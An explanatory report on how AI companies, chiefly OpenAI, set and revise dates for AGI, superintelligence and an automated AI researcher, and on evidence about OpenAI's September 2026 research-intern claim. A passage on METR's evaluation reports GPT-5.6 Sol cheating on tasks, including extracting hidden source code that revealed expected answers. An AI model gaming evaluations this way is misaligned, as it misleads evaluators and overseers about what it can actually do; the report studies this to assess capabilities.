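# How AI companies set target dates for superhuman AI, and what those dates do to their research

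## What is being dated, and is the date a target or a forecast?

Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have named years by which they aim, or expect, to build systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, or that do AI research themselves. OpenAI, for instance, set one goal for September 2026 and another for March 2028. Investors, governments and the companies' own researchers plan around such dates. But the dates are hard to compare, because two companies that name the same year may mean different systems, and one may be setting its staff a target while the other is making a forecast.

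OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the best-documented dates. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and in 2025 it opened a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name. Microsoft has long invested in OpenAI and also trains its own models. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build safe superintelligence and no other products.

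### What the years refer to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. An overview by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one early definition to 1997 writing on international security. Under that definition, AGI had to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation. Companies now define the term differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind divide AGI into levels. The laboratory's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the "Exceptional AGI" level for planning, which a system reaches when it matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems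 with a well-educated adult, using the kind of tests that psychologists give to people to score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

These definitions can give opposite answers about the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems replace labour, and the other three families did not support it. Aguilera Briones was the only person choosing and scoring the definitions, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. The individual verdicts may therefore be out of date, but it is harder to doubt that the definitions disagree.

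Wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, which Aguilera Briones also cites, AI researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, the even-odds date was 2116.

A single company can have two definitions of AGI. According to press reports cited by The Decoder, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft added the condition that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029. A system that met the charter's definition in 2028 might therefore not have counted as AGI under the contract until years later, if at all.

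Superintelligence is a higher bar. It means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes instead of "powerful AI". The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer and the internet as a remote employee does, and able to work alone for days or weeks at a time. Its developer must also be able to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so the date depends on the supply of chips as well as the model's intelligence.

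Some dates concern only AI research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an "automated research intern" is a system that people can give well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "automated AI researcher" would handle larger projects. Fortune (2026) says it could set its own research questions, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision.

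Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree and writes of progress towards it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and dates that only with the placeholder "20XX?".

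A company can give several years in one interview without contradicting itself, because each can refer to a different milestone. One laboratory might expect an automated AI researcher in 2028, AGI in 2030 and superintelligence later, since AI research takes place almost entirely on computers and may be easier to automate than other work. Another might expect the automated researcher to lead to AGI and superintelligence within months. A laboratory can also set a target year with little idea of how far its systems are from the goal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities partly because researchers still lack a clear way to tell how far AI systems are from matching them.

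### Four kinds of dated statement

A year attached to any of these machines may be a forecast, a target, a planning assumption or a promotional claim. Business writers have long complained that firms confuse these. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, section 1.2 of an OTexts textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, says that forecasts, plans and goals are "three different things", and that firms too often set goals with no plan for reaching them and no forecast of whether they are realistic.

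A forecast states when something is likely to happen, and a proper one includes a probability. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He gave no probability, and by 1980 he was plainly wrong. A single outcome can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, but a record of many forecasts can. If events given a 30% chance keep happening 60% of the time, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. The record for AI is not encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an analysis of 95 predictions from before 2015, in which the experts contradicted one another and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

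A target is a date that an organisation works towards, however likely it thinks it is to meet it. A target is not a claim that can be true or false, and missing it does not show that setting it was a mistake. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, warns software managers that a desirable or even mandatory target may not be achievable. He reserves the word "commitment" for something stronger, a promise to deliver particular functions at a particular quality by a certain date. Evidence discredits a target if it shows that nobody could have met it, or that the organisation never moved any staff or money to try.

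Organisations also need a date to plan budgets and projects around. This planning assumption may be well before the date anyone expects. Google DeepMind's safety plan treats the timeline as uncertain but still prepares for Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade, by concentrating on measures that developers could add to current systems whenever they need them. The assumption would be wrong if the date proved too late, or if the preparation sacrificed more than the protection was worth, but not simply because 2030 passed without Exceptional AGI. The plan leaves out slower, more basic research that might eventually bring greater safety benefits. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *broad timelines* thinks most people should accept that trade-off, arguing that early arrival is riskier and that work is easier to aim when less has changed in the meantime.

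A promotional claim is a dated statement made mainly to win something from its audience, such as money or attention, even if the speaker believes it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI sustain investment because they concern a future too vague for anyone to check. This argument applies better to "AGI, before very long" than to a defined system with a month attached, which outsiders can check when the month comes if the company lets them. When a claim is too vague to check, only indirect evidence is left: whether the speaker will give a definition and odds when pressed, and whether the company spends money as though it believed the date.

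### An invented company with three dates

Imagine a company whose forecasters have written down a definition of AGI and agreed on these chances that it will exist by the end of each year:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% |
| 2028 | 30% |
| 2029 | 41% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |

The remaining 25% covers later years and the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI. The median is the year in which the running total of probability reaches one half, here 2030. The forecasters therefore think AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2030 as it is to arrive later or never. The most likely single year is earlier, 2028, which adds 15 points to the total, more than any other year.

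The company sets 2028 as its target, though it estimates only a 30% chance of meeting it. That choice can still be sensible, because teams need one date to decide what to build first and how many chips to order. The chance is as high as 30% partly because everyone is working towards 2028. But it would be reckless to promise investors delivery that year.

The company plans its safety work around 2027. Suppose its safeguards could be ready at the start of 2027 or, at lower cost, at the start of 2028. The earlier date helps only if AGI arrives during 2027, which has a 10% chance in the table. If the safeguards work, finishing early is worth the extra cost whenever the harm of being unprepared is more than ten times that cost. A company that takes catastrophic risks seriously would easily meet that condition.

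A journalist might report all this under the headline "AGI by 2028", which turns the target into a forecast and leaves out the 30% chance and the years 2027 and 2030. Readers will then think the company was wrong if 2028 ends without AGI, even though it had put the chance of that at 70%, and will credit it with a prediction it never made if AGI does arrive.

Real coverage has dropped hedges in much the same way. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that on the current trajectory "we may be only a couple of years away" from early versions of true superintelligence. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* omits both "may" and "early versions". He had called OpenAI's two research goals "plausible". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* kept that word, but The Information reported the goals as a "very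 specific prediction". Amodei wrote that there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and made that the working assumption of his essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as a strong belief that "we will face" it in that time.

A less obvious error is to compare the most likely year in one forecast with the median in another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to newspapers that compared the *AI 2027* forecasters' old most likely year with their new median, though it acknowledges that the forecasters had not displayed the matching figures prominently. The same comparison would move the invented company's date from 2028 to 2030 even though nobody there had changed their mind.

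O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips* recommends asking whether a single date is an estimate or a target, and how probable it is. Nobody can score "AGI by 2028" without a probability. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, the invented company, which said 30%, scores 0.3² = 0.09, and a rival that said 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81. If AGI does arrive by then, the company scores 0.49 and the rival 0.01. Scoring also requires a definition of AGI, because without one people will not agree on whether the outcome is 1 or 0.

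OpenAI's charter gives a fuller statement, with a defined event, odds and a time window. OpenAI pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The charter leaves the specifics to later agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

### Reasons to name an early year or a late one

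A company's public date may differ from the one its forecasters would give in private. A near date can coordinate staff, because teams that share a deadline can agree on what to drop, but a date they think impossible has the opposite effect, so there is reason to leave some slack. In hiring, a near date attracts researchers who want to be present when superhuman AI is built, though it may put off those who are tired of hype. Companies raising capital usually give an earlier date because investors pay for a lead, at least until the company has to answer to them for a missed one. People who want to warn governments have reason to stress early possibilities, because laws take years, but if the predicted date passes uneventfully, governments are less likely to listen next time. A company that wants to avoid regulation can give a distant date, which makes rules look premature, or a near one, which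 lets it argue that rules would hand the lead to a rival.

The definition is open to the same pressures. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the operative definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that timing affects valuations and can trigger or delay regulation.

Unlike weather forecasters, companies can also affect whether their forecasts come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) draws on the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how pictures of future technology shape present action. On this account, a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to be fulfilled. A company that raises money by giving 2028 as its date for superhuman AI may build it sooner as a result. Most of these motives can make a stated date either earlier or later, so knowing that a speaker has one does not tell a reader which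 way to correct the date, or whether to correct it at all.

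## How did OpenAI arrive at September 2026 and March 2028?

OpenAI announced both dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day it completed a corporate restructuring. A month earlier, Altman had been vaguer, telling the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models" that do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025). Chess programs have done things people cannot for decades, so that forecast depends almost entirely on what "extraordinarily" means. In the livestream, OpenAI gave a month and a job for each system. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called this the company's first official timeline for AI research.

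### The livestream

Altman opened by promising unusual openness about OpenAI's research goals, then left the dates to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki first said that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind current AI systems, might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would speed up its researchers by using a great deal of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which Pachocki also called a fully automated AI researcher. Altman wrote in a recap on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI.

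Pachocki said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates, but that it currently organised its work around them. Altman said that they might be "totally wrong" and that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before", though he didn't name those goals. He called both dates plausible, but neither he nor Pachocki gave a probability.

The dates were therefore targets and planning assumptions. Altman's "plausible" added only a weak forecast, since the word could describe an event with a 20% chance or an 80% chance. He sounded surer a few minutes later, when he discussed data centres. OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of them, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. He said it would need much more if the work Pachocki had described succeeded, "which we think it will". The two statements don't conflict, since the work could succeed after March 2028. But a potential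 investor who heard only the data-centre remarks would have come away with a much firmer forecast than Altman gave when discussing the research.

An audience member later asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki expected people to look back on the present years as a period of transition. He said OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single point in time but had found progress more continuous. Computers had beaten people at chess, then at Go, then learned to use natural language and solve mathematical problems, and he said the gaps between these milestones were shrinking. Altman added that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to set a date for "a true automated AI researcher" and "define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

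This preference makes sense because people who disagree about whether a system is "general" may still agree on whether it finished a research project. OpenAI can also watch the system at work, since its own researchers are the first users. But the goal covers only one occupation, so a system could meet it and still be poor at running a shop or negotiating a contract.

But Altman and Pachocki did not say how large a research project had to be, how often the system had to succeed, how much help it could have or who would judge the result. Pachocki gave a task size for the intern in March 2026, about six months before the deadline. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he said that OpenAI was looking for a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person "a few days". For 2028, the same report describes a system of many agents,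 meaning AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence, which would tackle problems too large or complex for people alone. That goal is more demanding than the livestream's "larger research projects" and harder to test, because nobody can say how long a project would have taken a human team if no human team could have done it.

The first reactions mixed curiosity with mockery. The day after the livestream, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked in a headline how realistic the 2028 date was. She wrote that companies like OpenAI had sought an automated AI researcher for quite a while, which was one reason OpenAI had invested heavily in coding, a skill that models need to run experiments. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) described the plan for readers of the trade site eWeek, then joked that he was still waiting for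 an AI he could rely on to finish a single task. On AI safety forums, one writer hoped that OpenAI would fail, and another was glad that it had at least made its plans public.

Some coverage overstated the goals. Harvey described the 2028 system as one that would conduct original scientific research from start to finish, and The Decoder wrote that the intern would accelerate human scientific research. Pachocki had set both goals in the context of automating OpenAI's own work, which is AI research. That is a narrower goal, because AI research mostly requires code and chips, while a field like biology also requires growing cells. The mistake is understandable, since Pachocki had also said that OpenAI organised its entire research programme around speeding up scientific discovery.

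### Extrapolating from task length

Pachocki and Altman did not show a calculation that leads to March 2028. Pachocki did suggest measuring progress by how long people would need for the tasks that models can do, and he put current models at about five hours. His evidence was that they matched the best contestants in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

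Altman later recalled Pachocki's sequence as tasks of five seconds, five minutes and five hours. Each task is 60 times as long as the one before, so the next would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, long enough for a modest research project. Someone who trusts the sequence needs only an estimate of how fast task length grows to turn it into a date.

METR measures such rates by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months, though more recent estimates are closer to four months.

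This calculation is an illustration, not OpenAI's method. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and measured its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Suppose an automated AI researcher must be able to do a month of skilled work (167 hours) with the same 80% success rate. The horizon would then have to grow by a factor of 167 ÷ 3.1, or about 54, which is about 5.75 doublings. If it doubles every four months, that would take 23 months, until February 2028, just before OpenAI's March 2028 date. If it doubles every seven months, that would take 40 months, until July 2029.

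The answer also depends on how much work the system must be able to do:

| Length of task at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working days (24 hours) | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| Three working months (501 hours) | August 2028 | June 2030 |

The table's entry for a month of work falls one month before OpenAI's deadline, but this is weak support for the date because OpenAI's description doesn't single out a month of work. If a real research project takes three months, the same data and the faster rate give August 2028.

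The date also depends on the starting point. From Pachocki's five hours in October 2025, a working month is about five doublings away, which gives July 2027 at the faster rate and October 2028 at the slower one. March 2028 is near the middle of that range. But OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, described AI as able to do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour". Both figures may be right, since five hours is also more than one, and a contest problem is neater than typical software work. But a forecaster who starts from one hour instead of five needs 2.3 more doublings, which makes the date 9 to 16 months later.

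The required success rate can move the date just as far. In the table, a system that succeeds at three-day tasks 80% of the time does not arrive until 2027. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had its intern, which it also defined by tasks of a few days, but it had set no success rate and its definition allowed for human direction.

Extrapolating by doubling also assumes that a month-long research project is a longer version of a three-hour task, which seems to me the weakest part of the method. In a test, somebody has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as an answer. A researcher with a month must decide what to do when the second experiment contradicts the first, and may learn only in the last week that the question was a poor one. A model could get steadily better at work that other people have specified without improving as fast at choosing questions and dealing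 with conflicting results.

An agent that writes code in minutes still has to wait for a model to train, and it competes with human researchers for chips. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A company can also choose to pause until its safeguards are ready. All of these would delay the date. But the calculation assumes a fixed doubling time, and systems that speed up AI research could shorten it.

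Pachocki expected task length to keep growing, partly because of better algorithms and partly because models can use more compute while working on a problem. He saw "orders and orders of magnitude" of room to increase that compute, and thought a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough would justify using entire data centres. This makes the growth more believable, but the two dates don't specify how much the system would cost to run. A system that needs a data centre for each project might count as an automated researcher even if OpenAI could afford to run it on only a handful of projects.

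OpenAI had more than a trend to support its September 2026 goal. Altman said on the livestream that the company already had many of the pieces for its next advance and could predict "fairly well" what they would do in combination. That is a reasonable basis for a date eleven months away, but a much weaker one for March 2028, which was 29 months away and presumably depended on pieces OpenAI had yet to build.

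### How the wording changed

Between October 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI kept its target date of March 2028 but changed its description of what would exist by then. During that period, Altman also gave earlier dates for larger achievements.

OpenAI first changed its forecasts for scientific discovery. In the livestream, Altman had called it plausible that AI would make small discoveries in 2026 and medium or even larger ones by 2028. In its post of 6 November, OpenAI wrote that it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", though it said it could be wrong. The company was now more confident, but it predicted smaller discoveries for 2026 and no longer set a deadline for the significant ones, since a discovery in 2035 would also fit "2028 and beyond". The post did not repeat the March 2028 goal, but OpenAI judged that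 systems able to solve such hard problems seemed closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than to 20%. It expected systems that could do tasks lasting days or weeks "soon".

In February 2026, Altman said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Pachocki had said the previous October that superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away. The change is smaller than it looks, because "less than a decade" includes two years, and an early version is presumably easier to build than a mature one. Altman's timeline was still the most aggressive of any speaker at the summit, according to Hindustan Times. He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them, but he gave no way of measuring that capacity, so nobody will be able to check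 the prediction.

When journalists asked for evidence, Altman said an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems without published proofs. He also claimed that AI models had independently produced new results in theoretical physics. Results like these support a forecast that AI will make discoveries, but they are weaker evidence for superintelligence, since mathematicians chose the First Proof problems and a system that excels at proofs can be ordinary at much else. A day earlier at the same summit, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had questioned whether current architectures could reach even AGI. Altman replied that OpenAI was converting some of the biggest sceptics, though "maybe not some of the ones from today".

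OpenAI loosened the March 2028 goal in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, but they attached the date to the company's "internal belief" that by March 2028 it "may" have a "significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with its own staff. In October the goal had been a system that could deliver a larger project autonomously. Under the June wording, AI systems need to do only a share of the work, and that share could consist of debugging and literature searches. By mid-August 2026, on OpenAI's own figures, agents were putting in about three days of work in its research organisation for every day of human labour. If running time is the measure, OpenAI had already reached a significant fraction, a year and a half early.

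It is hard to tell whether the softer wording reflects lower expectations. Altman and Pachocki were writing for a general audience, and they said in the same essay that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, so they probably would not have wanted to promise a fully automated researcher there. They also predicted that AI doing AI research would become the main influence on the pace of progress within the next few years, which does not suggest they had lost confidence in the goal.

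In August Altman gave a date for AGI, which he had advised against doing the previous October. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, an article for TIME, reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, estimated that it was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) pointed out that this was an internal estimate, not a measurement, because there is no accepted scale for progress toward AGI. OpenAI had used the same percentage the previous November to describe progress toward an AI researcher.

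Altman's new date seems inconsistent with the March 2028 target. If systems meeting the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI existed at the end of 2026, it would be strange for computer-based work like AI research to take another 15 months to automate. Either Altman meant something less than the charter's AGI, or March 2028 had become a conservative target.

The interview suggests that Altman meant something less. According to Infobae, he put most weight on whether a system can invent new things, and he expected Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, to be the company's first to do so in a significant way. A model could meet that standard and still be unable to do most jobs. In the same interview, Pachocki still described automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher as a research goal. He said that Astra could take an idea for an experiment, write it into OpenAI's code, run it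 and return the results, but that somebody still had to supply the idea.

AGI remained hard to date after Astra came out in September. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought that people might look back and place the creation of AGI at "about this time", perhaps with this model. Days earlier, Altman had said on a podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Within about two weeks, OpenAI's leaders had said that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, suggested that it might already be here, and doubted that the word meant much. Altman had hoped to avoid roughly this problem by setting a date for an automated researcher instead.

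On 6 September, in the post that announced the intern, OpenAI wrote that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date was again attached to a system rather than a share of the work, and the phrase "strong progress" still doesn't give a probability of meeting it. Engadget quoted the phrase in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, but its subheading said more cautiously that the company "hopes" to have the system by then.

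The AI researcher planned for September 2026 would work under human supervision, whereas Pachocki had spoken in October 2025 of full automation. This may be a smaller reduction in ambition than it sounds, since a doctoral student can run a project alone for months and still have a supervisor. The size of the reduction depends on how often a human has to step in, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

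OpenAI also set conditions that Altman and Pachocki had not attached to the dates in the livestream. It wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version was not necessarily something to pursue. Whether and how to proceed would depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether OpenAI misjudged the difficulty or decided to wait.

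## Was the September 2026 goal met, and who decided?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It named no outside judge. Gear Live (2026), a small technology site, pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

The claim may still be true. The intern's job is to help OpenAI's own researchers, so people outside the company can't see most of its work. OpenAI probably did meet the published definition, but that definition is so modest that only quite a poor system would fail it.

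### A definition that came last

In October 2025, Altman spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant", as quoted by Engadget, but OpenAI gave no test for it. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) called the planned system an "autonomous AI research intern". Pachocki gave its task length that month as a few days. The September definition keeps that length but drops "autonomous", and the system now works "under human direction" on "well-defined" tasks.

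Those limits are fair for an intern, since human interns also get their tasks from someone else. But OpenAI published them after seeing its own results, and people who write a test at that point can fit it to the results without meaning to.

The definition sets no success rate, so a system would qualify even if it finished only one three-day task in twenty or needed correcting every hour. The definition also does not require the intern to speed up research, although Pachocki had given that as its purpose.

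### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's mid-August figure of 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human labour measures running time, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, spread over many agents running at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreports it as more than three days of "research output", but an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug still adds a full agent-workday. The figure is good evidence of how fast staff adopted the agents, whose total running time had been below human working time until June.

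The spending figures have the same weakness. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. In a later survey, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Staff evidently value the agents highly, though the trade was hypothetical.

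The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This measures research more directly, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI reported only that the rise was correlated with use of Codex, its coding agent. To separate the two causes, it would have to compare teams with similar compute but different access to agents. Some of the extra experiments may also be worth little, because agents make it easier to try a bad idea.

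The drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is more persuasive than the running-time and spending figures, which could rise without agents replacing anyone's work. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them. Agents had apparently taken over work that colleagues used to do.

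The success rates bear most directly on the definition. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge from the agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which would make the rates too high if researchers often abandoned failing agents without recording a result. A classifier can also mistake a plausible report for a correct one. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

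More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, though the count does not distinguish a one-line clarification from a rescue. These tasks would take a person one working day at most, while the definition refers to a few days. OpenAI gave no figure for longer tasks in its written account.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without help:

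| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between these two readings, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal. If the rates rose steadily, agents working alone in early September still failed at about two-thirds or more of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. If a three-day task were three such tasks in a row, each with an independent 35% chance of success, an agent would finish 0.35³, or about 4%, of three-day tasks unaided. This estimate is crude, because an agent that succeeds on the first day's work is probably more likely to succeed on the second's. But it suggests that OpenAI's claim depends heavily on the words "under human direction".

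Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

OpenAI measured the agents' output in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This crude measure probably understates planning, since deciding to abandon a project takes fewer words than writing its code. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's own statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

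None of these measures establishes that OpenAI's models were improving faster. *Research acceleration*'s November sequel gave some evidence on this, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agent running time had risen elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The elevenfold rise in running time therefore accompanied progress about 17% faster than Epoch's trend. This comparison may understate the agents' contribution, because research takes time to show up in finished models. But staff also told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6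 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people.

### What outsiders found

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

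If "a few days" means three working days (24 hours), Sol falls short of an intern that succeeds half the time on the lowest estimate, and is well past one on the other two. METR's data therefore cannot settle the September claim. METR did conclude, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development (R&D), but OpenAI had not claimed it would. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

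The horizon is much shorter on OpenAI's real tasks. If agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, their 50% horizon on that work was probably no more than about three hours, well below METR's lowest estimate for a model from June. Part of the gap may come from how each organisation judged success. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a scoring program, while a researcher's request may leave out things a colleague would know.

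Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no program could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for GPUs. It could search the web but could not find the answer there. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

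The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

The research was poor. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' hypotheses, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later identified. Fixing those flaws required changing the experiments, but the agents mainly added caveats to their conclusions.

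Two papers are a small sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time (0.7²). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The specific failures are stronger evidence than the score, particularly since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, showed nearly all of the same failures when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments.

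This is some of the best outside support for OpenAI's September claim. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments over six days, with almost no technical help, can plausibly do well-defined tasks that take a person a few days. But an automated AI researcher will have to notice that an approach has failed and think of a better one, and the agents in this study were bad at both.

### Anthropic grades itself too

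Anthropic published its own measure of automation, the R&D Automation Index, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Slack messages and other internal work records to rate its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

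Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. OpenAI's intern, which works under human direction, would probably be at AL3 or AL4, so Anthropic could presumably have announced an intern too.

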